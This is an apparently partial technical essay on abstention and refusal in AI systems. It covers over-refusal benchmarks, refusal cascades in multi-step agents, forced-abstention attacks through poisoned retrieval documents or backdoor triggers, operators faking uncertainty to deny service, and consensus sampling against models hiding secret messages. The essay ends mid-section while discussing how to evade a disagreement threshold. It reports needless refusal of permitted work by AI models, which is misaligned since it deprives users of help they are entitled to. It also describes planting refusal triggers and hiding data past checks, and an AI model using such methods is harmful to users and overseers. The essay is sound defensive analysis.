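Even an accurate warning sign gives mostly false alarms when the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its threshold flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, a total of 5,085, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are harmful. In general,

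$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $h$ is the share of harmful requests that the threshold flags and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it flags. If ten times as many requests were harmful, the proportion of flags that were correct would still be only 15%. For half the flags to be correct at the original rate of harm, the threshold could flag no more than 0.09% of harmless requests.

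The assumed 90% is generous for a disagreement threshold, because the threshold doesn't flag an answer when every model gives it the same low score. The calculation also leaves out people who provoke refusals on purpose.

Some of the 4,995 blocked drafts would have been wrong, just as a quarter of the answers withheld from deserving requests were wrong in the earlier example of 1,000 requests. That doesn't justify refusing the requests, because a wrong answer to a legitimate request is a reason to write a better draft or pass the request to someone else.

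### What the refusal tests measure

The first test built specifically for over-refusal was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. Later tests used language models to produce prompts in bulk. OR-Bench, for example, has 80,000 prompts developed from lists of toxic words, including a hard subset of 1,319. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives recent refusal rates for six commercial models on these and other tests. The table lists the percentage of supposedly harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words.

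| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PHTest | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

Models have almost no room left to improve on XSTest, but they still refuse between 15% and 45% of the prompts in the newer FalseReject. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because it is less clear which prompts are harmless when a machine wrote them to look dangerous.

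The rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Anthropic runs a classifier that can stop a request before or while Claude Opus 5 answers it, and Jordan counted these blocks separately. The classifier stopped 17.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, so Opus 5 users would have gone without an answer to 23.6% of them, nearly four times the rate in the table. A disagreement threshold would also be separate from the model and would withhold drafts after the model had written them, so a test that looked only at the model's own text would miss every refusal the threshold caused.

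A low score on XSTest is therefore little evidence of how a model handles specialist work or requests that are strange without sounding dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests one specialist field, the computational design of proteins, with 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same kind of task and differ mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In one set, for example, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin.

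Nineteen models received identical prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the prompts concern ordinary human proteins, so even if the most restrictive model refused all the other prompts, it must have wrongly refused at least about 84% of these routine research questions. In the same year, leading models refused almost nothing on XSTest.

Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier models tended to hedge on the riskiest prompts while still giving some help. A threshold that can only release or withhold a draft offers no such middle option.

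### Who bears the refusals

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences by telling 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and then do a simple task. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence followed from another, rating a text's politeness and rating a text's offensiveness.

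Averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the models refused 14.7% of the time when given the persona of a Black person, 12.3% for a white person, and a little over 8% for a Muslim, a transgender man or a transgender woman. They refused between 4% and 5% of the time for a man, a woman, an atheist or an able-bodied person. The high rate for the white persona suggests that any mention of race set off refusals, even when the group wasn't a minority.

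The task and the model affected refusal rates more than the persona did. Average refusal rates were 1.4% for the logic task and 14.7% for rating offensiveness, where individual models ranged from 0% to 87%. Refusals nearly disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models but rose from the first generation of Gemma to the second. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. Their experiment measures how a model responds when it plays a Black or Muslim person, which may differ from how it treats Black or Muslim users.

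A disagreement threshold could lead to more refusals for some groups than others even if no reward model responded to any mention of a group. Suppose that 90% of all requests are familiar, with a typical error of 0.10 in the table of errors above, and 10% are unusual, with a typical error of 0.25. The system then refuses about 4% of all requests, and nearly all of those are unusual. It refuses 20% of the requests from a user whose requests are unusual half the time, but 2% from a user with one unusual request in 20.

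What counts as unusual depends on the training data. A Jain cook who asks how to rid a sack of rice of weevils without killing any of them is asking a question that is ordinary for her, but reward models trained mostly on other people's questions may have been trained on few like it. This argument depends on the assumed error rates, and the persona experiment doesn't test it, since none of the 16 models used a panel. Developers could check it by publishing over-refusal rates for different groups and subjects alongside the average.

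### Refusal cascades

In a refusal cascade, one needless abstention leads to others, or small risks of abstention add up across rules, steps, models or rounds of training.

Rules add up if the system abstains whenever any two principles conflict. A panel of five principles contains ten pairs. If each pair conflicts on 1% of requests, independently of the rest, then at least one pair conflicts on

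$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

of requests. The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the ten pairs always conflicted on the same requests, the total would stay at 1%. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, for which the same formula gives 88%, but the 21 principles in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* conflicted in only 15% to 20% of cases. Either most pairs of principles conflict far less than 1% of the time, or their conflicts cluster on the same questions.

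With a threshold on the standard deviation, a single outlying score has less effect on a larger panel of reward models. If one model scores an answer 0.2 and all the others score it 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.24 on a panel of five and 0.18 on a panel of ten. A threshold of 0.2 therefore blocks the answer only on the smaller panel. Adding principles still creates more opportunities for disagreement.

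Long tasks create a similar problem. AI agents now carry out work in dozens of steps, and an agent with a 2% chance of needlessly refusing at each of 50 steps will refuse at least once in $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of tasks. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a chance per step of at most about 0.1%. Even 0.4%, the lowest XSTest rate in Jordan's table, would interrupt 18% of tasks if it applied to every step.

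There is some evidence that refusals stop long tasks. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal in the middle of a protein-design pipeline ends the whole run, because each stage needs the output of the one before. They cite an earlier test of AI agents using protein-design tools, in which three of six leading models refused every task. However, those models refused whole tasks, which is different from a small risk of refusal accumulating at each step. The 64% figure is a calculation that assumes refusals at different steps are independent. If refusals clustered in a few sensitive projects, those projects would rarely finish, but most other tasks would. An agent that can rephrase a step and try again would also do better than the formula predicts.

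Refusals may also spread when one model treats another's refusal as a sign of danger, as a coordinating model might when it asks several assistants for help. In the base-rate example, a flag is 18 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one (90% against 5%). If the odds of harm start at about 1 in 1,000, one flag raises the probability of harm to 1.8%. If the coordinator treats refusals as independent flags of the same strength, two refusals in total raise the probability to 24%, and three raise it to 85%.

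Yet the second and third assistants may have refused only because they saw the first one's refusal, or because they share its training data. In the extreme case, three refusals contain no more information than one, and the correct probability is still 1.8%. This is the shared-error problem from the previous section, with refusals in place of scores. This argument uses invented numbers, so it doesn't show how often deployed systems behave this way.

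The remaining route runs through training data. If a developer records the system's refusals and trains the next model on them, that model may learn to refuse similar requests even without a threshold. Let the threshold cause needless refusals of 5% of requests in every round, and let the next model inherit a fraction $g$ of all the needless refusals in the previous round. The over-refusal rate then follows

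$$r_{t+1} = 5\% + g\,r_t$$

and settles at $5\%/(1-g)$, which is 10% if $g$ is 0.5 and 50% if $g$ is 0.9.

Experiments support part of this explanation. Lu and colleagues showed that training models to refuse harmful prompts also makes them more likely to refuse harmless ones. During training, one of their models reached about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" cause much of this over-refusal. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and compared refusals containing a stock phrase and an explanation with refusals containing only the explanation.

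With the stock phrase, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Without the phrase, it complied with 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Explanations that named the specific danger in each request raised compliance with the safe prompts to 80%.

A system that abstains by sending everyone the same short apology would therefore produce especially bad training data. But both studies trained on refusals of harmful prompts, and neither trained a model on its own needless refusals over several rounds. They make the feedback loop plausible but don't measure $g$. A policy can also learn to refuse because refusals earn safe scores, which is a separate problem from copying old refusals.

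### Whether over-refusal is a fair price

Some people will accept all this for the sake of caution, because a needless refusal is usually a small annoyance, while a single harmful answer can be a disaster. In the base-rate example, the threshold blocks about 55 harmless requests for every harmful one. That is worth accepting if the harmful answer would have helped someone make a pathogen, but not if it would have been a tasteless joke.

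This argument is persuasive when the possible harm is extreme. It is a much weaker defence of a general disagreement threshold, which applies equally to requests for jokes and requests about pathogens.

Even if the system refuses an average of 55 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, making it slightly more cautious can add far more refusals per harmful request stopped. Suppose the designer lowers the threshold so that the system flags 95% of harmful requests instead of 90%, and 12% of harmless ones instead of 5%. It now stops five more harmful requests and refuses 6,993 more harmless ones, or about 1,400 for each additional harmful request stopped. Someone who considers an average of 55 acceptable might still reject a change that adds refusals at this rate.

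Refusals can do harm too. If the beekeeper gets no answer and resorts to a clumsier method, the bees may die more slowly. Harmful users may also get what they want elsewhere, which reduces the benefit of refusing them.

More refusals don't always bring more safety. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model separated risky prompts from benign ones with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, so its added refusals fell on less risky prompts.

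When harmful requests are rare, a threshold that separates them well from harmless ones can still flag mostly harmless requests. The hypothetical threshold in the base-rate example has a J of 0.85, higher than that of any model in *RefusalBench*, but more than 98% of the requests it flags are harmless.

### Training models to refuse less

Several methods published in 2026 reduced over-refusal with little or no measured loss of safety, which suggests that safety does not require over-refusal.

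Before safety training, Lu and colleagues used a method called contrastive refinement to help the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. The method uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. It moves the model's internal representations of the two groups apart while keeping the later layers fixed. Ordinary safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts, is then less likely to make it refuse the harmless ones too.

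On OR-Bench, which was not used in this training, the share of harmless prompts that the model Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%. Its safety score, the share of harmful prompts to which it responded safely, fell from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B answered 85% of harmless prompts, up from 59%, and its safety score fell from 93% to 91%. The smallest model improved on both measures. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one test of general knowledge also fell, from 45% to 39%, and a language model acting as judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version only 46% of the time.

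*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar thought such models often refuse because their reasoning never properly covers what a suspicious request might mean. On harmful prompts, their training rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a limit, and rewards the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. The rewards have to apply to the reasoning and the answer separately, because when Kim and Kumar combined them into one total for the whole response, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and the answers to harmless prompts got worse.

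SEAR-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety under attack with compliance on harmless prompts. A version trained only on the safety of its final answers scored 0.892, and an earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model that refused everything would have perfect safety and zero compliance but still score 0.71. SEAR-1.5B's gain of 0.038 over the version trained only on final answers is encouraging, but the combined score doesn't show how much of it came from fewer needless refusals.

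All these methods, including Kim and Kim's removal of stock phrases, change the policy that writes the answers, but not the reward models or the threshold used to check its drafts. A policy trained in any of these ways might be more likely to write answer A for the beekeeper, but the threshold would still block it.

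## Attackers who force refusals, and the price of requiring agreement

Attackers can also cause over-refusal deliberately. In forced abstention, an attacker raises the disagreement among a system's reward models until the system refuses legitimate requests. The attacker wants to stop other people from getting answers, for example to disable a rival company's assistant, rather than to obtain a particular answer. Security researchers call this an attack on availability, or a denial-of-service attack.

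Most research on attacks against chatbots concerns jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers to their own requests. Someone who provokes refusals of their own requests harms only themselves, so an attacker who wants to force abstention must interfere with other people's requests. The attacker might alter the text that reaches the system, the documents it consults or the data its developers train it on.

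### How little an attacker has to change

Misleading one reward model can be enough. Suppose that all but one of a panel's $K$ models give an answer the same score, and that the attacker moves the remaining score away from the others by $\delta$. The standard deviation of the scores is then $\delta\sqrt{K-1}/K$, so the system abstains when

$$\delta > \frac{\tau K}{\sqrt{K-1}}$$

With five models and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.2, the attacker must shift one model's score by more than 0.5. For example, if four models correctly score a good answer 0.8, pushing the fifth below 0.3 blocks it. One outlying score counts for less on a larger panel. If the other models score an answer 0.8 and no score can fall below zero, a single misled model cannot block the answer on a panel of 15 or more.

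Lowering the threshold makes it harder to get a bad answer through, because an attacker must keep all the scores closer together, but it also makes abstention easier to force. At a threshold of 0.1, the shift needed to force abstention on a panel of five falls to 0.25.

If a system defers to a person instead of refusing, an attack can overload the staff who review its cases. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day and defers 2% of them, so its staff handle 200 cases. If an attack raises the share to 60%, the same staff face 6,000 cases, and the few that need a person's judgment are delayed by the rest.

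*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes this danger for certifiers, which try to prove that small changes to an input could not have altered a neural network's output. The system abstains when the proof fails. Lorenz and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data to plant a hidden trigger that cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier's guarantees remained valid, but they covered very few inputs. Existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect.

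A robustness test that counts every abstention as a success can miss such attacks entirely, because a system that always abstains would get a perfect score. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalizes a classifier for both the errors and the abstentions that an attacker can cause. The penalty for an abstention depends on how far the attacker altered the input, so a designer can set a large penalty for abstaining on an input that has barely changed.

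### Studies of induced refusals

Experiments on language models have caused false refusals on a large scale. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested safeguards that screen requests for dangerous content, using requests that included programming, mathematics and reading comprehension questions. When they added a harmless-looking text of about 30 characters to users' requests, the safeguard Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97% of them. In another test, a ChatGPT model refused 78% of requests after they fine-tuned it on 20 poisoned examples. These models are now old, so the results are good evidence that the attack is possible but weaker evidence of how current systems would fare.

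In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that look up documents before answering a question. They planted documents that triggered the language model's safety training, so it refused ordinary questions. They counted only questions the system could answer before the attack. Across eight language models, the attack blocked between 65% and 97% of these questions on one dataset, and between about 25% and 69% on two others. GPT-4 refused 79% on the first dataset and about 25% on each of the others.

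The planted documents made up about 0.1% of each collection. That figure understates the effort the attack took, because the collections held millions of documents and these results required one planted document for every targeted question. When the attackers knew how the system searched its documents, one planted text could affect several questions. Suo and colleagues tried several defences, including paraphrasing and filtering out duplicate texts, and found some of them insufficient.

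Neither study attacked a panel of reward models, and a panel would respond differently. Planted text that sounds dangerous might lower every model's score by a similar amount. Disagreement would then stay low, and the system would abstain only if it also required a minimum mean score. To force abstention through the disagreement threshold, an attacker needs text that affects some models more than others. If the planted text makes the policy itself refuse, the panel offers no protection, because its models may all give that refusal a similar score.

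### Operators who abuse uncertainty

The company that runs a system can also use abstention to deny service to people it chooses. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model report that it is uncertain about them. The lender then sends them through a long review that many will abandon, so its records show apparent caution and few outright rejections.

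To show that this can work, Rabanser and colleagues trained models to be right but unsure about a chosen group. If a decision has $C$ possible outcomes, the training pushes the model's probability for the correct one towards

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

where a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the correct outcome slightly ahead. In a test on loan data, there were two outcomes and $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, so the target was 60%. A lender that abstained below 75% confidence would therefore send nearly the whole group to review.

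The group in this test consisted of people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after. Overall accuracy also barely changed, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

What did change was the model's calibration. If a model is right about 94% of a group while claiming 60% confidence, it is far too unsure of itself. The proposed audit looks for such gaps while keeping the lender's model secret:

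1. The lender commits to one model by cryptographic means, so it cannot later substitute another.
2. The model makes predictions for a set of reference cases, and the lender proves that the predictions came from that model.
3. The proof sorts the predictions into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

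Steps 2 to 4 use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. On the loan data, the average calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029 after the manipulation, and the gap in the targeted band was 0.11. That gap is much smaller than the difference between 94% and 60%, probably because the band also contained applicants the model was really unsure about. A lender that targets a small group can partly hide it among such applicants.

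The audit has other limits. It works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A model can also fail because it was badly calibrated by accident, so failing doesn't prove bad intent. The proofs took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but 333 seconds for a model that estimated age from photographs, so 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

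Passing the audit is also weak evidence that a model abstains on the right cases. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that calibration alone cannot correct a model that ranks its predictions badly. For example, a model that assigned 90% confidence to every decision and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not separate its correct decisions from its incorrect ones.

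An operator with a panel of reward models would have more ways to do this. Suppose a property company runs an assistant for tenants and would rather not help them challenge rent increases. It could add a model for "legal caution" that gives such answers low scores, then tell tenants that its models disagree. The audit as it stands could not detect this, because disagreement is not a probability that can be compared with accuracy. An auditor would need people to judge the withheld drafts. If the drafts on rent increases were as good as those the company released on other subjects, the disagreement would be a weak reason to withhold them.

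### Consensus sampling

Any system that requires agreement among several models has to trade safety against abstention. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the clearest formal account of this trade-off. It addresses dangers that nobody can find by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Its method relies on the models that write answers, not on models that score them. If several models would have written the same answer with similar probability, one hostile model among them cannot have had much influence on it.

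The designer has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The designer also sets a maximum number of rounds, $R$. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models would have written exactly this answer, and sort the probabilities from smallest to largest.
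3. Divide the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities by the average of all $k$.
4. Return the answer with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, start another round.

If all $R$ rounds fail, the system abstains. In an example with three models, two of them assumed safe, the models' probabilities of writing an answer might be 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The ratio is then 0.025 divided by 0.03, so the system returns the answer 83% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.3, it returns the answer only 0.1% of the time, because only one model was likely to write it.

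The guarantee on risk has a short proof. In step 1, the chance of drawing an answer $y$ is the average of the probabilities that all $k$ models give it. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 cancels that average, so the chance that a round returns $y$ is exactly the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average for any $s$ models, including the safest $s$. The chance that one round returns an unsafe answer is therefore at most the average risk of the safest $s$ models, and over $R$ rounds it is at most $R$ times that. The bound holds without anyone defining which answers are unsafe.

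The same argument gives the abstention rate. Let $p_{(i)}(y)$ be the $i$th smallest probability for answer $y$. The chance that a round returns any answer at all is

$$Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

and the system abstains only if every round fails, so

$$P(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R$$

$Z$ measures how much the models overlap. It is 1 if all the models assign the same probability to each answer, and 0 if, for each answer, at least $s$ of them would never write it.

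### The exchange between risk and abstention

Kalai and colleagues consider three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2. The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. They prove that $Z$ is then at least $0.2/2 = 0.1$, whatever the third model does, so the system abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$. The table compares this limit on abstention with the bound on risk, given as a multiple of the two safest models' average risk.

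| Rounds ($R$) | Abstention, at most | Risk, at most | Risk if $Z$ is known to be at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 times | 1 times |
| 10 | 35% | 10 times | 6.5 times |
| 20 | 12% | 20 times | 8.8 times |
| 44 | 1% | 44 times | 9.9 times |

The last column follows because the system reaches a later round only if the earlier ones failed. The risk is at most $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots$ times the safe models' average, with one term per round, and this sum never reaches 10. A designer who was sure of the overlap would have a better guarantee than the general one, which holds even if the overlap is unknown.

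Whether a tenfold increase matters depends on how safe the safe models are. If their average risk is one in a million, the bound is still only one in 100,000, but if it is 1%, the bound is 10%. Consensus sampling therefore works better against dangers that a safe model almost never produces by accident, such as hidden messages, than against mistakes that good models often make.

Kalai and colleagues prove that any other way of combining the same models must either abstain more often or give a weaker guarantee against the worst choice of safe models. A designer who wants less abstention at the same risk needs models that overlap more.

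### Why a safe majority is needed

The third model in this case can force abstention to some extent. It does the most damage by always writing something the other two never would, so that it assigns zero probability to all their answers. For any answer the safe models might give, the two smallest probabilities are then zero and the lower of the safe models' two values, which average to half that lower value. This makes $Z$ exactly 0.1, so the system abstains in 35% of cases at $R = 10$. If the third model instead copied one of the safe ones, $Z$ would be 0.6 and the system would abstain in about 0.01% of cases.

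If there are at least $s$ hostile models, they can do more harm by making the system always abstain. Suppose two of four models are hostile and $s = 2$. The hostile models can give zero to every answer that the others might write, which makes the two smallest values for each of those answers zero. $Z$ then falls to zero, and the system abstains. A safe majority prevents this because it leaves fewer than $s$ hostile models.

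Setting $s = 1$ gives the strongest protection against unsafe answers, since the guarantee then requires only one safe model. But each answer's chance of release then depends on the smallest probability any model assigns to it, so a single hostile model can force abstention, as Kalai and colleagues note. A threshold on the spread of five reward scores has a similar weakness, because one misled model can block an answer that the other four rate highly.

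### The image test

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with 30 short prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources produced ordinary images. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each of its images without visibly altering them. A plain mixture, which returns the output of a randomly picked source, never abstains.

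| Method | Abstention | Images with the hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 1$ | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 2$ | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 3$ | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R = 4$ | 0% | 0% |

The 33% follows from the design, since one source in three was unsafe. With 30 prompts, the zeros are compatible with true rates of up to 12%. The abstention formula suggests that the last row was slightly lucky. Both ordinary sources used the same image model, so they overlapped completely, while the hostile source never produced their images. $Z$ is therefore one half, which gives expected abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. All four observed rates are compatible with these.

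The test was easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their hostile source was very easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. Two independently trained image models would also overlap much less than two copies of the same model.

Repeated use weakens the protection. A single answer can reveal at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits from the hostile models, or about 2.3 bits at $R = 4$. The card number took 67 bits, so it could not fit into one image, but a hostile source could spread it over about 29 images without violating the guarantee.

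### Overlap in long texts

The most serious limit is that two harmless language models may hardly overlap when they write long texts. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods. Small differences in style compound with every word. Suppose two models choose between two options for each word, independently of the words before. One picks the first option 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single word, but at most 0.13 after 100 words and less than 0.00004 after 500.

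With a hostile third model, it would take more than 37,000 rounds to reduce abstention on the 500-word text to 50%. Real models may need fewer rounds, because a writer who starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep to it, so the later choices are not independent. Models' answers are also more likely to overlap when they are short and tightly specified, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no.

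Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap but leave most of that work to future research. For example, several large models could each give short hints to a small model that the designer trusts, and the small model would write the answer. Another option is to multiply every answer's chance of acceptance by $2^L$, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the bound on risk by $2^L$.

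Even when overlap is good, requiring agreement also discards an excellent answer that only one model would have written. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the lone model with the best answer might also be the hostile one. That reasoning is sound when sabotage is a real possibility, but it is much less persuasive for a question like the beekeeper's, where the unusual answer is better and nobody is attempting sabotage.

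### A version that always answers

A reply published a month later, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same $R$ rounds. If they all fail, it shortlists up to $s$ rejected answers with the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities for each and returns the answer with the highest total.

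The paper's proof bounds the risk of an unsafe answer by

$$R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\,\rho$$

where $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho$ is the chance that the final selection picks an unsafe answer. The proof then drops the second term as negligible, which in cryptography means that it shrinks extremely fast as some chosen parameter grows. It also keeps $R$ no larger than the number of models, so that it can state the bound as $k\mu$.

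These two steps are compatible only if the number of models grows without limit and $Z$ does not shrink as they are added. No real system meets that condition. With three models and a $Z$ of 0.1, at most three rounds are allowed, and $(1-Z)^R$ is at least 73%. Reducing it to 1% would take 44 models. Allowing more rounds doesn't restore the $3\mu$ bound either, because the risk can then approach $\mu/Z$, which is $10\mu$ in this example.

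The dropped term can be large. In the paper's experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% to 83% of runs, depending on how the unsafe models behaved. Both methods run the same rounds, so the new method has to fall back on its final selection equally often.

This final selection can favour a hostile model. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, and $R = 2$. The hostile model always writes the same answer, which the safe models would never write. Ordinary consensus sampling never returns that answer and abstains 81% of the time. Under the new method, the shortlist has room for both rejected answers, and the total for each is its largest probability. The hostile answer has a probability of 1, so it is selected whenever the hostile model wrote at least one of the two. This happens in 49% of cases, compared with 33% when picking a model at random.

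*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports much better results in the published experiments. The experimenters measured how often the final answer came from a safe model and counted abstentions as failures. The remaining answers came from unsafe models, which they simulated by altering the probabilities of safe ones. The table gives shares of all runs.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
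|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models but roughly doubled the number from unsafe ones. When a minority of models were unsafe, about 13% of the answers that replaced abstentions came from unsafe models, or roughly one for every seven from safe models. Under collusion, the share was about 20%. Seven more safe models' answers for each additional unsafe one may be a good trade for homework help, but it would be a terrible one if the unsafe model might plant a security hole in a bank's software.

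These figures give some support to the new method. Of the answers users received, 17% came from unsafe models under the reliable version, compared with 28% under ordinary consensus sampling. But an unsafe model can also write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is designed to let such answers through when the safe models would have written them too. The experiment recorded which model wrote each answer but not whether the answer was harmful, so it can't show which method is safer.

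### Probabilities and reward scores

Both methods compare how likely each model is to generate an answer, whereas a panel of reward models compares how highly each model scores it. The methods' guarantees therefore do not transfer to such a panel. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible answers must add up to 1, so a hostile model that makes one answer more likely has to make others less likely. A reward model has no such constraint and can give every answer the top score. The proof of the risk bound also depends on drawing answers from the same models whose probabilities it compares.

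*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a variant for models whose probabilities are unavailable, in which each model scores every candidate answer by how strongly it supports that answer. This would be much closer to a panel of reward models, but the paper does not test the variant or prove anything about it.

The conflict between safety and abstention carries over to reward models in a general form. Models from different developers are less likely to share a flaw, but they are also less likely to agree on a harmless answer. Similarly, a panel of reward models with less correlated errors has a more accurate mean score, but its members disagree more. A designer who replaces near-copies with more independent reward models should therefore raise the disagreement threshold for abstaining, or the better panel will refuse more requests.

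## Attackers who keep disagreement low

Evasion is an attack that gets the system to give a bad answer while keeping the disagreement among its reward models under the threshold. The attacker may be a user who wants harmful help, or an outsider who wants other users to get wrong answers. An evader deliberately searches for answers like the beekeeper's answer C, which arose by accident and was worthless but low in disagreement.

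As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether attackers can evade a panel of reward models with an abstention threshold. The strongest evidence comes from image classifiers that can decline to classify.

### The attacker's problem

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, put the problem in a general form. The attacker changes an input $x$ by $\delta$, and the size of the change must stay below a budget $\varepsilon$, for instance because people would notice a larger change to an image. If $U$ is the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, the attacker solves

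$$\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < \varepsilon$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the attacker lowers the uncertainty $U$, which Ledda and colleagues call an overconfidence attack. With $\gamma = -1$ the attacker raises $U$, an underconfidence attack that corresponds to forced abstention. For a panel of reward models, $U$ is the disagreement among them. One of the examples of overconfidence that Ledda and colleagues give is a crowd-counting system used by police. If an attacker lowers its reported uncertainty, officers may trust a count that is far too low.

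The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, but evasion also requires the answer to be bad. This makes evasion harder if the attacker has to cause the mistake, but every system also makes mistakes on its own. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack that raised a classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions and lowered its confidence in the right ones. The attack left all the predictions unchanged, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed it.

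Attackers also differ in what they know. One who has copies of the panel's members can compute the disagreement on any draft before submitting anything. One who knows only the threshold knows how low the disagreement must be but cannot measure it directly. An attacker who knows neither has to practise on other models and hope the results carry over, or submit many requests and see which ones the system answers. In the image experiments below, the attacker has full access to the classifier, so the results show what a well-informed attacker can do. Ledda and colleagues did not test attackers with less access, which they left to future work.

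### Shared origins

The case for treating disagreement as a weak barrier has three premises and a conclusion:

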